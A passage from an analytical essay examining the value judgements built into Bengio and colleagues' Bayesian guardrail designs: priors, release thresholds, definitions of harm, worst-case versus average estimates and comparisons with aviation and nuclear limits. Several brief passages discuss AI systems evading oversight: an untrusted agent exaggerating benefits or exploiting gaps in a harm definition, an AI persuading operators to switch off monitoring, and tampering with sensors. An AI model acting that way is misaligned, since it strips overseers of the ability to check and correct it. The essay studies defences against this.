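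The ten-sample estimate is unbiased because it averages 1%, with occasional values of 10% or more. But a guardrail with a 0.1% cut-off acts on each estimate separately, so it would release the answer nine times out of ten. Using fewer samples for a rare danger therefore tends to produce misses rather than false alarms. Somebody has to decide which questions are worth 500 samples. Giving every question the same number is also a decision, because it means checking a question about nerve agents no more carefully than one about football.

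Limited computation also affects which theories the network keeps during training. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that a theory can lose probability because the network doesn't have enough computation to work out the theory's predictions. For instance, chemistry replaces quantum physics when the molecules are large. They expect a theory to be at a disadvantage if it needs extra computation that doesn't help explain the data or the subjects the developers chose to focus on. So if the developers don't focus on a danger, the network may lose a theory that would have predicted it.

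The network might also never find the right theory. To reduce this risk, Bengio and colleagues would give it all existing human theories to start from. That should help most with dangers that somebody has already thought about.

### Do these choices wash out?

Bengio and colleagues can reply that none of this affects what the Predictor is trained to learn. All the permitted training objectives have the same minimum, so with enough computation the network approaches the same posterior whatever the scoring rule or practice questions. Until then, they recommend using safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. With enough informative data, different priors should also lead to the same conclusions.

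The first part of the reply is correct about the scoring rule, the practice questions and the amount of computation. These choices affect only how far the network is from the posterior and on which subjects it is furthest away. They matter as long as that distance affects someone's decision, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring that distance to future work.

But the prior, the dataset and the labels define the posterior. If the developers chose a language in which the safe-dose model is short, a bigger network will only reproduce the effect of that choice more exactly, so the reply has to rely on data to correct it.

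Data do correct the prior when events are common. Suppose two designers want to estimate how often a certain kind of answer leads to harm. The first starts by treating all rates between 0 and 100% as equally probable, and the second gives more weight to rates near the two ends. Statisticians have defended both priors as neutral. If *s* out of *n* answers have led to harm, the probability that the next one will is

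(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the first designer and (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) for the second.

After 500 harmful answers out of 1,000, both designers estimate a 50% chance of harm. After 1,000 answers and no harm, the first estimates 0.10% and the second 0.05%. More harmless answers will lower both estimates, but the first will stay about twice the second. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1% would start to release these answers after about 1,000 harmless cases under the first prior, and after about 500 under the second. Those cases would have to come from a source other than the guardrail's own releases, since it would withhold the answers until then.

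The designers' best response is that the Predictor can learn about large disasters from small accidents and laboratory experiments, because the 2026 design assumes that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future. This is convincing for a deadly toxin, because chemists know a lot about how poisons act and how the effect depends on the dose. It is less convincing for one of the paper's own examples, an AI system that persuades its operators to switch off their monitoring. There are few past cases to learn that mechanism from, so the prior would have much more influence on the answer.

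### Moral choices and arbitrary ones

Only some of these choices are moral judgements. A choice is a moral judgement if justifying it requires saying how bad something is or whose losses matter more. The choice of harmful event clearly qualifies, as does the decision to train the predictor ten times as much on questions about toxins as on questions about football. Deciding how reliable a record must be to count as a fact, or how many samples to use on a dangerous question, is partly a moral judgement too, even if engineers treat it as routine.

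The choice of language for the prior is usually arbitrary. An engineer who picks one programming language over another to measure the length of theories probably has no view about dioxins. The choice can still do as much damage as a moral one, since an unsafe dose is just as harmful when nobody intended it.

The two kinds of choice need different remedies, though. For an arbitrary choice, the retraining test described earlier is enough, because nobody needs to defend the choice of language where networks trained with different languages agree. The test isn't enough for a moral choice, because two networks barely trained on questions about pain may agree perfectly and both be wrong. The developers would also still have to explain to the patients why they gave pain the lowest priority.

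An arbitrary choice can also become a moral one when people learn what it does. A developer who uses log loss out of habit isn't taking sides between the guardrail and the tomato grower. Once she has seen the comparison of A and B, choosing a scoring rule again means deciding whether the errors should fall on the guardrail or the tomato grower.

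## Who decides what counts as harm, and how unlikely it must be?

In the Guardrail's 2026 design, people have to name a harmful event, *H*, and decide how far the system may raise its probability. Developers can't overlook these settings, because the code won't run until someone fills them in. It is easier to miss a bias in a scoring rule, since developers can train a network without noticing that the rule favours some users over others.

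The release threshold α limits how far a single answer may raise the log-odds of *H*. If an answer makes *H* less likely, the Guardrail counts the change as zero. A separate limit, *A*_safe, applies to the rise from the whole deployment.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of *H* a normative decision that people should make, and they say the same of *A*_safe. The value of α determines how much extra danger one answer may impose on someone, but they say only that it should be chosen "conservatively to account for estimation error", which makes it sound like a matter for engineers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should choose the threshold, while the paper leaves *H* and *A*_safe to the designer.

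### Turning "harm" into an event

In one of the paper's examples of *H*, the system "meaningfully" reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, a chatbot causes severe mental-health harm to a certain number of initially healthy users. Someone has to decide which reductions are meaningful, which conditions are severe and how many users must be harmed. The second example also leaves out users who were already ill, who may be the most likely to be harmed by a chatbot.

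Calling something a harm partly means calling it bad, so a probability of harm mixes fact with interpretation. A figure of 2% might mean that someone has a 2% chance of dying, or that some lesser event is certain and the Predictor assigns 2% weight to a reading of "harm" that includes it. Medical evidence could change the first figure, while the second depends on what people mean by "harm".

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an answer violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the answer if that probability is too high. In the 2026 design, the posterior averages over the readings instead.

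These methods can give very different results. Suppose a user asks for a strict diet, and the rule forbids serious harm to users:

| Reading of "serious harm" | Weight of the reading | Probability of harm on that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 50% | 0.1% |
| Any lasting illness | 30% | 1% |
| Lasting distress about food, or anything worse | 20% | 20% |

The average is about 4%. But the probability of violating at least one reading is 20%, because the broadest reading includes the other two. A guardrail with a limit of 10% would release the diet under the 2026 method and block it under the 2025 one. (The same choice between an average and the worst plausible case arises for theories about how the world works.)

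Averaging gives little protection to people whose idea of harm is unusual. The 2025 method protects them better, but it gives a veto to anyone who can get a reading accepted as plausible. If one accepted reading counts all encouragement to lose weight as serious harm, the guardrail will block every weight-loss diet.

Designers can avoid much of this by asking the Predictor about events that don't need interpreting, such as admission to hospital within a year. People would then decide which events matter, and the Predictor would only have to estimate how likely they are. This fits the intended division of labour, and Dressel's perfect scientist would work in the same way.

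But a list of concrete events has gaps. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that *H* doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes. This is reasonable when the Guardrail checks the Predictor's own answers, since the Predictor has no goals that finding a gap would serve. It is less reasonable when the Guardrail checks an untrusted agent, which might find an action that does great damage without causing any listed event.

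### What a rise in log-odds permits

A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. How much probability this adds depends on how likely *H* was to begin with:

| Probability of *H* without the answer | Probability with the answer | Added probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.105 in a million | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10.9% | almost 1 in 100 |
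| 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 40 |

Suppose *H* is a suicide attempt by the user and α is 0.1. The Guardrail would allow about 90,000 times as much added risk for someone whose risk is already 10% as for someone whose risk is one in a million, a rule few people would choose if they saw it written out.

Log-odds work better than percentage points for rare catastrophes. An answer that raises the probability of a man-made pandemic from one in a million to ten in a million adds only 0.0009 percentage points, so a guardrail that blocked only additions above 0.1 percentage points would let the answer through. But the log-odds rise by 2.3, so a Guardrail with α set to 0.1 would withhold it.

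Expected harm depends on the added probability, though, so limiting expected harm requires an α that changes with the starting probability of *H*. To keep the added probability below one in 10,000, α would have to be about 0.001 when *H* starts at 10%, and about 4.6 when it starts at one in a million.

Log-odds also become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. This hides changes below ε. If ε is one in a million, an answer that raises the probability of *H* from one in a billion to one in a million appears to change nothing. If *H* would kill a billion people, that answer adds about 1,000 expected deaths. Some cut-off is sensible, because a network probably can't distinguish such small probabilities reliably, but whoever sets ε is also deciding which risks are too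 small to count.

### Many small risks

α alone can't keep the whole deployment safe. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of *H* by just under 0.1, and the effects add up. Together they multiply the odds by about 20,000, which turns a probability of one in a million into one of about 2%.

This is why the design needs *A*_safe. If *A*_safe is 1 and the designers expect to release a million answers, they could divide it equally among them and set α at one millionth. That would be wasteful, because answers about football would use none of their share while many useful answers about medicine would exceed theirs. Bengio and colleagues also mention a running budget, from which the system would subtract the risk of each answer. Someone who asked a medical question in December might then get no answer, even though the system answered the same question in January. Either method requires the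 designers to show how the effects of single answers combine, which the paper leaves to future work.

A stricter *A*_safe can also weaken the paper's main theorem, which puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. More Predictors count as dangerous under a stricter limit, so the largest share of dangerous ones in any band may rise, which would raise the bound.

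### When withholding an answer is dangerous

The Guardrail compares giving each answer with giving no answer, which is assumed to have little effect. Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action. For a self-driving car on a motorway, that action can't simply be to stop.

Even when a system only answers questions, withholding an answer can do harm that *H* doesn't cover. Suppose *H* is a deliberate poisoning, and a doctor asks how an antidote works. The answer would raise the probability of *H* from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, which is a rise of 0.18 in the log-odds. It would also lower the patient's risk of dying from 10% to 2%. With α at 0.1, the Guardrail withholds the answer. This prevents a one-in-five-million increase in the risk of a deliberate poisoning, but leaves the patient's risk of dying 8 percentage points higher. If *H* had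 been "someone dies of poisoning", the answer would have made *H* less likely and the Guardrail would have released it.

Comparing an answer with silence can also make the Guardrail too permissive. In the toxin example, the Guardrail withheld an answer that would have raised the probability of harm from 1% to 30%. Suppose another company's chatbot would probably give the user the same information, so that the probability of harm is 28.5% even if the Guardrail withholds the answer. Answering then raises the probability only from 28.5% to 30%, and the Guardrail releases the answer. Two companies using this test could each release the answer because the other would.

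Many AI developers measure risk in this way, as the difference from a chosen baseline, or "marginal risk", according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The baseline may be, for example, the developer's own previous model, competitors' models or what people can do without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without anyone's measurements showing it. A limit on the total probability of *H*, as well as on the rise, would catch this.

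### Fixed limits and expected benefit

Neither α nor *A*_safe depends on how useful an answer is. Under expected utility, it should matter. If an answer brings a benefit *B* and adds a probability *p* of a loss *L*, releasing it is worthwhile when *pL* < *B*. The highest tolerable probability is therefore

*B*/*L*.

This is the same threshold as before, set by the losses from the two kinds of error. Withholding a harmless answer loses *B*, releasing a harmful one loses *L* − *B*, and *B* divided by the sum of the two losses is *B*/*L*.

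A fixed limit on the probability of harm ignores how much an answer is worth. Suppose a guardrail withholds any answer that adds more than a 0.1% chance of polluting a village well, which would do a million euros of damage. One grower asks about a spray that makes apples shinier. The answer is worth 10 euros to him and adds a 0.05% risk, so the guardrail releases it, although the expected damage is 500 euros. Another grower asks how to save her orchard from blight. The answer is worth 20,000 euros to her and adds a 1% risk, so the guardrail withholds it, although the expected damage is 10,000 euros. By expected utility, the highest tolerable risk was 0.001% for the shiny apples and 2% for the orchard.

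There are good reasons to use a fixed limit anyway. It is simple, since the system only has to estimate harm. It also makes people accountable, because after an accident an investigator can check whether the estimate exceeded the published limit. Without one, the investigator would have to work out how valuable the developers thought the answer was.

Estimates of benefit are also easy to inflate. If a grower claims that her orchard is worth ten times its true value, the tolerable risk rises tenfold. An untrusted agent could exaggerate the benefits of its plan to get it approved, and companies that earn money from releasing answers have reason to think those answers valuable. Besides, the grower gets the benefit of the spray, while the risk falls on the neighbours who drink from the well. They may reasonably object to a rule that lets her profit outweigh their risk.

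Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under great uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify. It fails if a loss is infinite, because *B*/*L* is then zero and no risk is tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises this problem for human extinction and suggests the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers can act on this principle, but they still have to judge which precautions are reasonable, and so how much to value safety.

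Setting a fixed limit also involves judging benefits. A limit of 0.1% amounts to assuming that every answer is worth a thousandth of the harm it might cause. Designers could publish different limits for different kinds of question, such as a higher one for saving crops than for polishing fruit, and so recover much of what they lose with a single limit. Investigators could still check these limits, and users couldn't raise them by exaggerating the benefits, though they might lie about which kind of question they were asking.

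Engineers building guardrails for today's agents also tend to fix one kind of error and let the other vary. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, lets people choose a "harm budget" and uses recorded examples to find a threshold that stays within it. *DreamGuard* (2026) sets its thresholds by how many false alarms people will accept on safe tasks. If harmful actions became harder to recognise, *CORA* would interrupt more safe tasks once recalibrated, while *DreamGuard* would let more harmful actions through.

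### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have worked with numerical limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration began attaching probabilities to system failures in 1982 because aircraft were depending on more and more complex systems, and it wanted to ensure that these didn't make catastrophic accidents more likely. Working groups of an advisory committee recommended the later revisions.

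Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* derives the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per ten million hours. Safety was supposed to improve, so the target became less than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness then divides this target among 100 possible failures that could kill people, the number it assumes for a large aircraft. That leaves one in a billion per hour for each failure.

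This resembles dividing *A*_safe among individual answers. The target for all systems together was a value judgement, and the limit for each failure was calculated from it. But aviation had an accident record to start from, and engineers could roughly estimate how many ways an aircraft might fail. The designers of an oracle have no record of the catastrophes they fear most, and they don't know how many dangerous questions people will ask.

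The FAA doesn't rely on probabilities alone. It forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is, and it intends numerical analysis to supplement engineers' judgement. Under a comparable rule, certain answers would need a second, independent check before the Guardrail released them, even if the Predictor gave them a low probability of harm.

British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk of death, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They can therefore consider the cost of safety in this range, but cost can't justify exceeding the upper limit. A guardrail could work the same way, weighing benefits only when the risk lay between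 two fixed limits.

### Limits in AI safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety. They and others have since published frameworks with thresholds for action, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts. Most of these thresholds are levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to the workshop report, phrases like "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, since the probability of harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and what defences are in place.

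Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided what was acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy defined this by listing the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as meant to disclose the absolute risk, even where Anthropic's models add little to it. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

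In a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta says it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if it can't reduce the danger. Below that limit, it considers risks and benefits together. The word "uniquely" makes the limit depend on how much danger a model adds, so a model might stay below it because a competitor's model was already just as dangerous.

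Regulators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Computation is easy to measure, but it is an even poorer guide than capability to how likely a particular harm is.

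Governments have also drawn on developers' frameworks when writing laws, and GovAI gives California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. Developers know their models best, but they profit from releasing them, which is a reason to distrust their view of how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, and that this has allowed the industry to justify weaker standards by appealing to an arms race.

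Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let the public help set limits, for instance through panels of people with different interests. Such a panel wouldn't need to understand log-odds. It could decide that an oracle may add at most one in a million to the yearly probability of a certain disaster. If the Predictor's estimate of that probability without the oracle were one in 100,000, the designers could set *A*_safe for a year's deployment at about 0.095. If the world became more dangerous and this baseline doubled, they would have to lower *A*_safe to about 0.049 to stay within the panel's limit.

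## Should a guardrail trust its average belief or its most pessimistic plausible theory?

Once people have defined a harm and set a limit on its probability, the guardrail needs a number to compare with that limit. It could use the posterior probability of harm, which averages over all the theories the system considers possible. But if one of those theories predicts disaster and turns out to be true, the average will have understated the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead using the probability given by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

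### The committee and the cut-off

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the members vote on how likely an action is to do harm, the majority may outvote the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct estimate is among those it considered.

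Real theories aren't equally plausible, and a guardrail that consulted every conceivable theory would block everything. The rule therefore consults only theories with enough posterior probability. We rank the theories from most to least probable, and a theory counts as plausible if

its posterior ≥ *k* × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it).

The number *k* is the plausibility cut-off. (The 2024 paper calls it α, but it is unrelated to the release threshold α in the 2026 design.) At *k* = 1 only the most probable theory counts, and more theories count at lower values.

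Suppose a grower asks whether she can mix two sprays in a closed shed, and the system has three theories about the mixture:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of poisoning | Highest *k* at which it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sprays don't react | 0.70 | 0.001 | 1 |
| They give off a little gas | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| They give off a lot of gas | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The average probability of poisoning is 0.051. The cautious estimate is 0.001 if *k* is 0.5, 0.02 if *k* is 0.1, and 0.9 if *k* is 0.04. With a limit of 0.03, the cautious rule allows the mixture when *k* is 0.5 or 0.1 and blocks it when *k* is 0.04, although the evidence and the limit are the same each time.

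At the first two settings, the "cautious" estimate is lower than the average, so a guardrail using the average would block a mixture that the cautious one allows. The average always gives the third theory some weight, while the cautious rule either relies on that theory entirely or ignores it.

The result also depends on how we divide up theories. Suppose the third theory comes in two versions that differ only in the colour of the gas, each with a posterior of 0.025. At *k* = 0.04 the rule excludes both versions, so the cautious estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.02, while the average stays at 0.051. The rule can therefore overlook a danger that could arise in many slightly different ways. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring both the cautious estimate and the average to be below the limit.

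### Two bounds on the true probability of harm

The first bound, Proposition 3.3, is the probability of harm under the theory for which the posterior times that probability is highest. It doesn't use *k*. For the sprays, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.045, so the estimate is the third theory's probability of harm, 0.9.

This bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The true theory then eventually becomes and remains the most probable. From then on, the theory we pick has a posterior no higher than the true theory's, but its posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as high. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true one. The proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes. Independent draws are also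 unrealistic for an agent, because its actions change what it observes.

Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption and uses the cut-off. Let δ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept. If

*k* < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

The proof relies on the fact that strong evidence against the true theory is rare. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the share ever reaches 20 times its starting price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell at that price. So with a probability of at least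 95%, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior. In that case, if *k* is less than a twentieth of the prior, the true theory always counts as plausible, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one.

The necessary *k* can be tiny. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, *k* must be below 0.0005. Under Bengio's description-length prior, a true theory that takes 20 bits to describe has a prior of about one in a million, so *k* must be below about one in 20 million. In a language where the theory takes more bits, *k* must be even lower. Developers can't calculate the right value because it depends on the prior of the true theory, and they don't know which theory is true.

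If the true theory has a prior of zero, no *k* is small enough. The 2024 paper illustrates this with a fair coin and a Bayesian who considers only biased ones. Suppose one theory gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%. The posterior swings for ever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads is the harmful event, then whenever the 40% theory is probable enough for the 60% theory to be excluded, the cautious estimate of harm is 40%, although the true probability is 50%.

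The cautious rule has an advantage when data can't distinguish between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both make the same predictions, so data can't change their relative probability. If *k* is low enough, both count as plausible. The guardrail can then block even the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm. A guardrail that used the average would block the attempt only if the prior had given that theory enough weight.

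### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent plays a slot machine, or "bandit", with ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm either has or lacks each of ten features, and its average reward is the number of features it has that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts with all 1,024 possible lists equally probable, learns from its rewards, and tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards.

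But if a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Before each step, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. If it forbids all ten, the game ends. The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 games, at several limits:

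- One used the average over the posterior. It prevented all deaths at low limits but allowed many at higher ones, and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- One used the cautious estimate with various values of *k*. With *k* near 0, it forbade almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at higher limits. With *k* near 1, it rarely intervened and deaths were frequent. Middling values gave results similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
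- One used the estimate from Proposition 3.3. It was about as restrictive as the cautious rule with a low *k*, although the game violates the proposition's assumptions.
- One cheated by using the true probabilities. It allowed almost no deaths at low limits but many at a limit of 10%.

Even with perfect knowledge, a 10% limit on the risk of each step is unsafe over a whole game, since 25 steps at 10% risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. Raising *k* increased the reward up to a point, but at the 10% limit and high *k*, the agent died so early that it earned less. Below that point, the best *k* depends on how much reward would offset an explosion, which the game's rules don't specify.

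The researchers also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the truth. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires a *k* below about 0.00005. At much larger values, where the theorem guarantees little or nothing, the estimate was still high enough most of the time. But for the arms that mattered most, those with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large *k* usually gave too low an estimate. The good overall record came mainly from less dangerous arms.

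### Is a worst-case estimate still a credence?

At *k* = 0.04, the cautious estimate for poisoning is 0.9. Under the same rule, the estimate for "nobody is poisoned" is its highest plausible probability, 0.999, which comes from the first theory. Credences in a statement and its opposite have to add up to 1, but these add up to 1.899. The 0.9 isn't calibrated either, because if the posterior is right, poisoning would follow in about 5% of such cases.

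Which forecast is pessimistic also depends on what someone fears. For the grower with seedlings, it is the highest plausible probability of frost. For a neighbour who needs a frost to make ice wine from grapes left on the vine, it is the lowest. An oracle that reported the highest probability to everyone would be cautious for the grower but reckless for the neighbour. It would also violate independence, as the forecaster did by saying 30% to be safe.

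The worst case makes more sense as part of a decision rule. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler studied people who act on a set of probability distributions instead of one. They proved that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when they match a rule called maxmin expected utility, which finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option for which that figure is highest.

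One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, by the philosopher Paul Weirich, describes a simplified version of a well-known puzzle that shows the axiom's appeal. One urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or green wins, and no single probability of red in the second urn can explain both preferences.

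Maxmin expected utility can explain them. Suppose someone thinks the second urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. A 100-dollar bet on either colour from that urn is worth 40 dollars in the worst case, compared with 50 dollars at the first urn. If she tosses a coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is 50% regardless of what the second urn contains, so this mixture of the two bets is better than either one.

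The cautious guardrail compares the highest plausible probability of harm with a limit. Maxmin expected utility gives the same rule if the limit is *B*/*L*, the answer's benefit divided by the possible loss. So although 0.9 is correct as one theory's probability of harm, using it in place of the overall probability is already a decision about how to treat uncertainty.

It can be hard to tell how much of such a rule reflects belief and how much reflects attitude toward uncertainty. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of distributions from a person's choices, so a wide set could reflect poor information or a strong dislike of uncertainty. Nehring (2016) observes that when we treat such models as descriptions of taste, we tend to lose sight of the ambiguity itself and see only people's aversion to it. We can separate belief from attitude in the guardrail because the posterior represents belief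 and *k* represents attitude.

Weirich discusses a theory by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin with much the same structure. They would discard probability assignments that aren't reliable enough, then apply the maxmin rule to the rest. How reliable an assignment has to be depends on how much "epistemic risk" the person accepts, meaning the risk of discarding the correct assignment. In the 2024 bound, δ limits that risk, so choosing *k* involves a value judgement, as choosing the limit does.

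The two choices can also interact to make the guardrail more cautious than the people who set the limit intended. A limit of 0.03 suits people who think a miss is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. But at *k* = 0.04, a theory with a posterior of 0.04 and a probability of harm just above 0.03 can block an action even if every other theory rates it as harmless. In that case, the average probability of harm is only about 0.0012, and blocking the action minimises expected loss only if a miss is more than 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

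One good reason for pessimism is that a mistaken theory affects many answers at once. If the system releases 1,000 answers like the one about the sprays, we should expect about 51 poisonings. But this average includes a 5% chance that the third theory is true and about 900 people are poisoned. We can use expected utility to take this risk seriously, without a worst-case rule. Weirich would keep expected utility and count the risk someone takes as part of the outcome. Similarly, a society that could cope with 51 poisonings but not 900 can give the larger disaster extra weight in its utilities and still use the average probabilities.

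### Overcaution

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems in the 2024 paper. Some simple theories fit any amount of data but still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a theory might match the true one on everything so far but predict that the next answer about cabbages will cause a disaster.

Past data can't provide evidence against this addition. If the addition takes ten bits to state, the alarming theory's posterior stays at about a thousandth of the true theory's. Suppose the two theories have nearly all the probability between them. With *k* = 0.0005, the alarming theory counts as plausible, and the guardrail will never release an answer about cabbages. If the guardrail used its average belief instead, the alarming theory would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of harm.

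They suggest that a mentor could help, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an idealised agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models. One number determines the size of the set and so how pessimistic the agent is. Because pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, it can defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. This works best where someone can safely show the agent what to do, and there may be no such mentor for a chemical procedure that nobody has tried.

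### Errors in the calculation itself

Pessimism about theories doesn't protect against a mistake that affects all of them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk assessment only gives the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if flawed) × *P*(flawed).

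Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. For larger risks the correction matters little. It might change 10% to 10.001%.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis for the Brookhaven collider in the United States put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which was weaker evidence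 than it seemed because nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower than the original, though it too depended on a complex model.

A guardrail has the same problem. Suppose 1% of its estimates on some subject are badly wrong, and 20% of the answers with those wrong estimates would do harm. These errors alone create a 0.2% risk of harm, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% shouldn't release any answer on that subject, even if the Predictor reports a probability of zero. Taking the highest estimate among the plausible theories doesn't help if the network has miscalculated which theories are plausible. Ord and colleagues say that using the most extreme assumptions compatible with the data is not enough.

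They recommend independent checks. If a second network also failed on 1% of questions, and its failures were unrelated to the first network's, both would fail on only 0.01% of questions, and the risk from errors would fall to 0.002%. But networks trained on the same text would often fail together, so the improvement would be smaller.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed that the guardrail reject questions whose premises have a probability close to zero, because a conditional probability is undefined when its premise has a probability of zero.

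Ord and colleagues' correction averages over possibilities, including the possibility that the argument is flawed, and weights each by its probability. Their answer to the charge that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, depends on this averaging. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. They don't cancel under a worst-case rule, which can forbid an action because of one far-fetched theory and forbid doing nothing because of another. The 2024 guardrail avoids this deadlock only because it never estimates the harm from not acting.

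### Averages with a safety margin

In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues return to the average belief and add a safety margin. If the Predictor is very likely to be within one percentage point of the posterior, and people want the posterior probability of harm to be below 3%, the system should release only answers for which the Predictor estimates that probability at below 2%. (The actual Guardrail compares log-odds, but the principle is the same.) For future work, they suggest estimating the Predictor's error, so that the threshold can be stricter where the error is larger.

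This margin allows for differences between the Predictor and the posterior, but not between the posterior and the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument is relative to the posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern the harm that would actually occur. With a limit of 10% and a margin of one percentage point, the 2026 approach would allow the grower to mix her sprays, because the average is 5.1%. The cautious rule with *k* = 0.04 would stop her. If the third theory is true, mixing the sprays gives her a 90% chance of being poisoned.

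Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to provide some caution by itself, since any dangerous possibility it includes raises the average probability of harm. But each possibility raises that average only in proportion to its own probability. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 10,000 that predicts certain disaster adds 0.01 percentage points.

The average is still the better choice for a system meant to keep probabilities apart from decisions. The Predictor's number remains a credence that people with different fears can use, and all the deliberate caution is in the limit and the margin, where they can see and argue about it. The stronger guarantee of 2024 requires a *k* that nobody can calculate, and a *k* low enough to be safe may block nearly everything. If people want more protection against poisoning, they can lower the limit from 10% to 3%, which also stops the grower.

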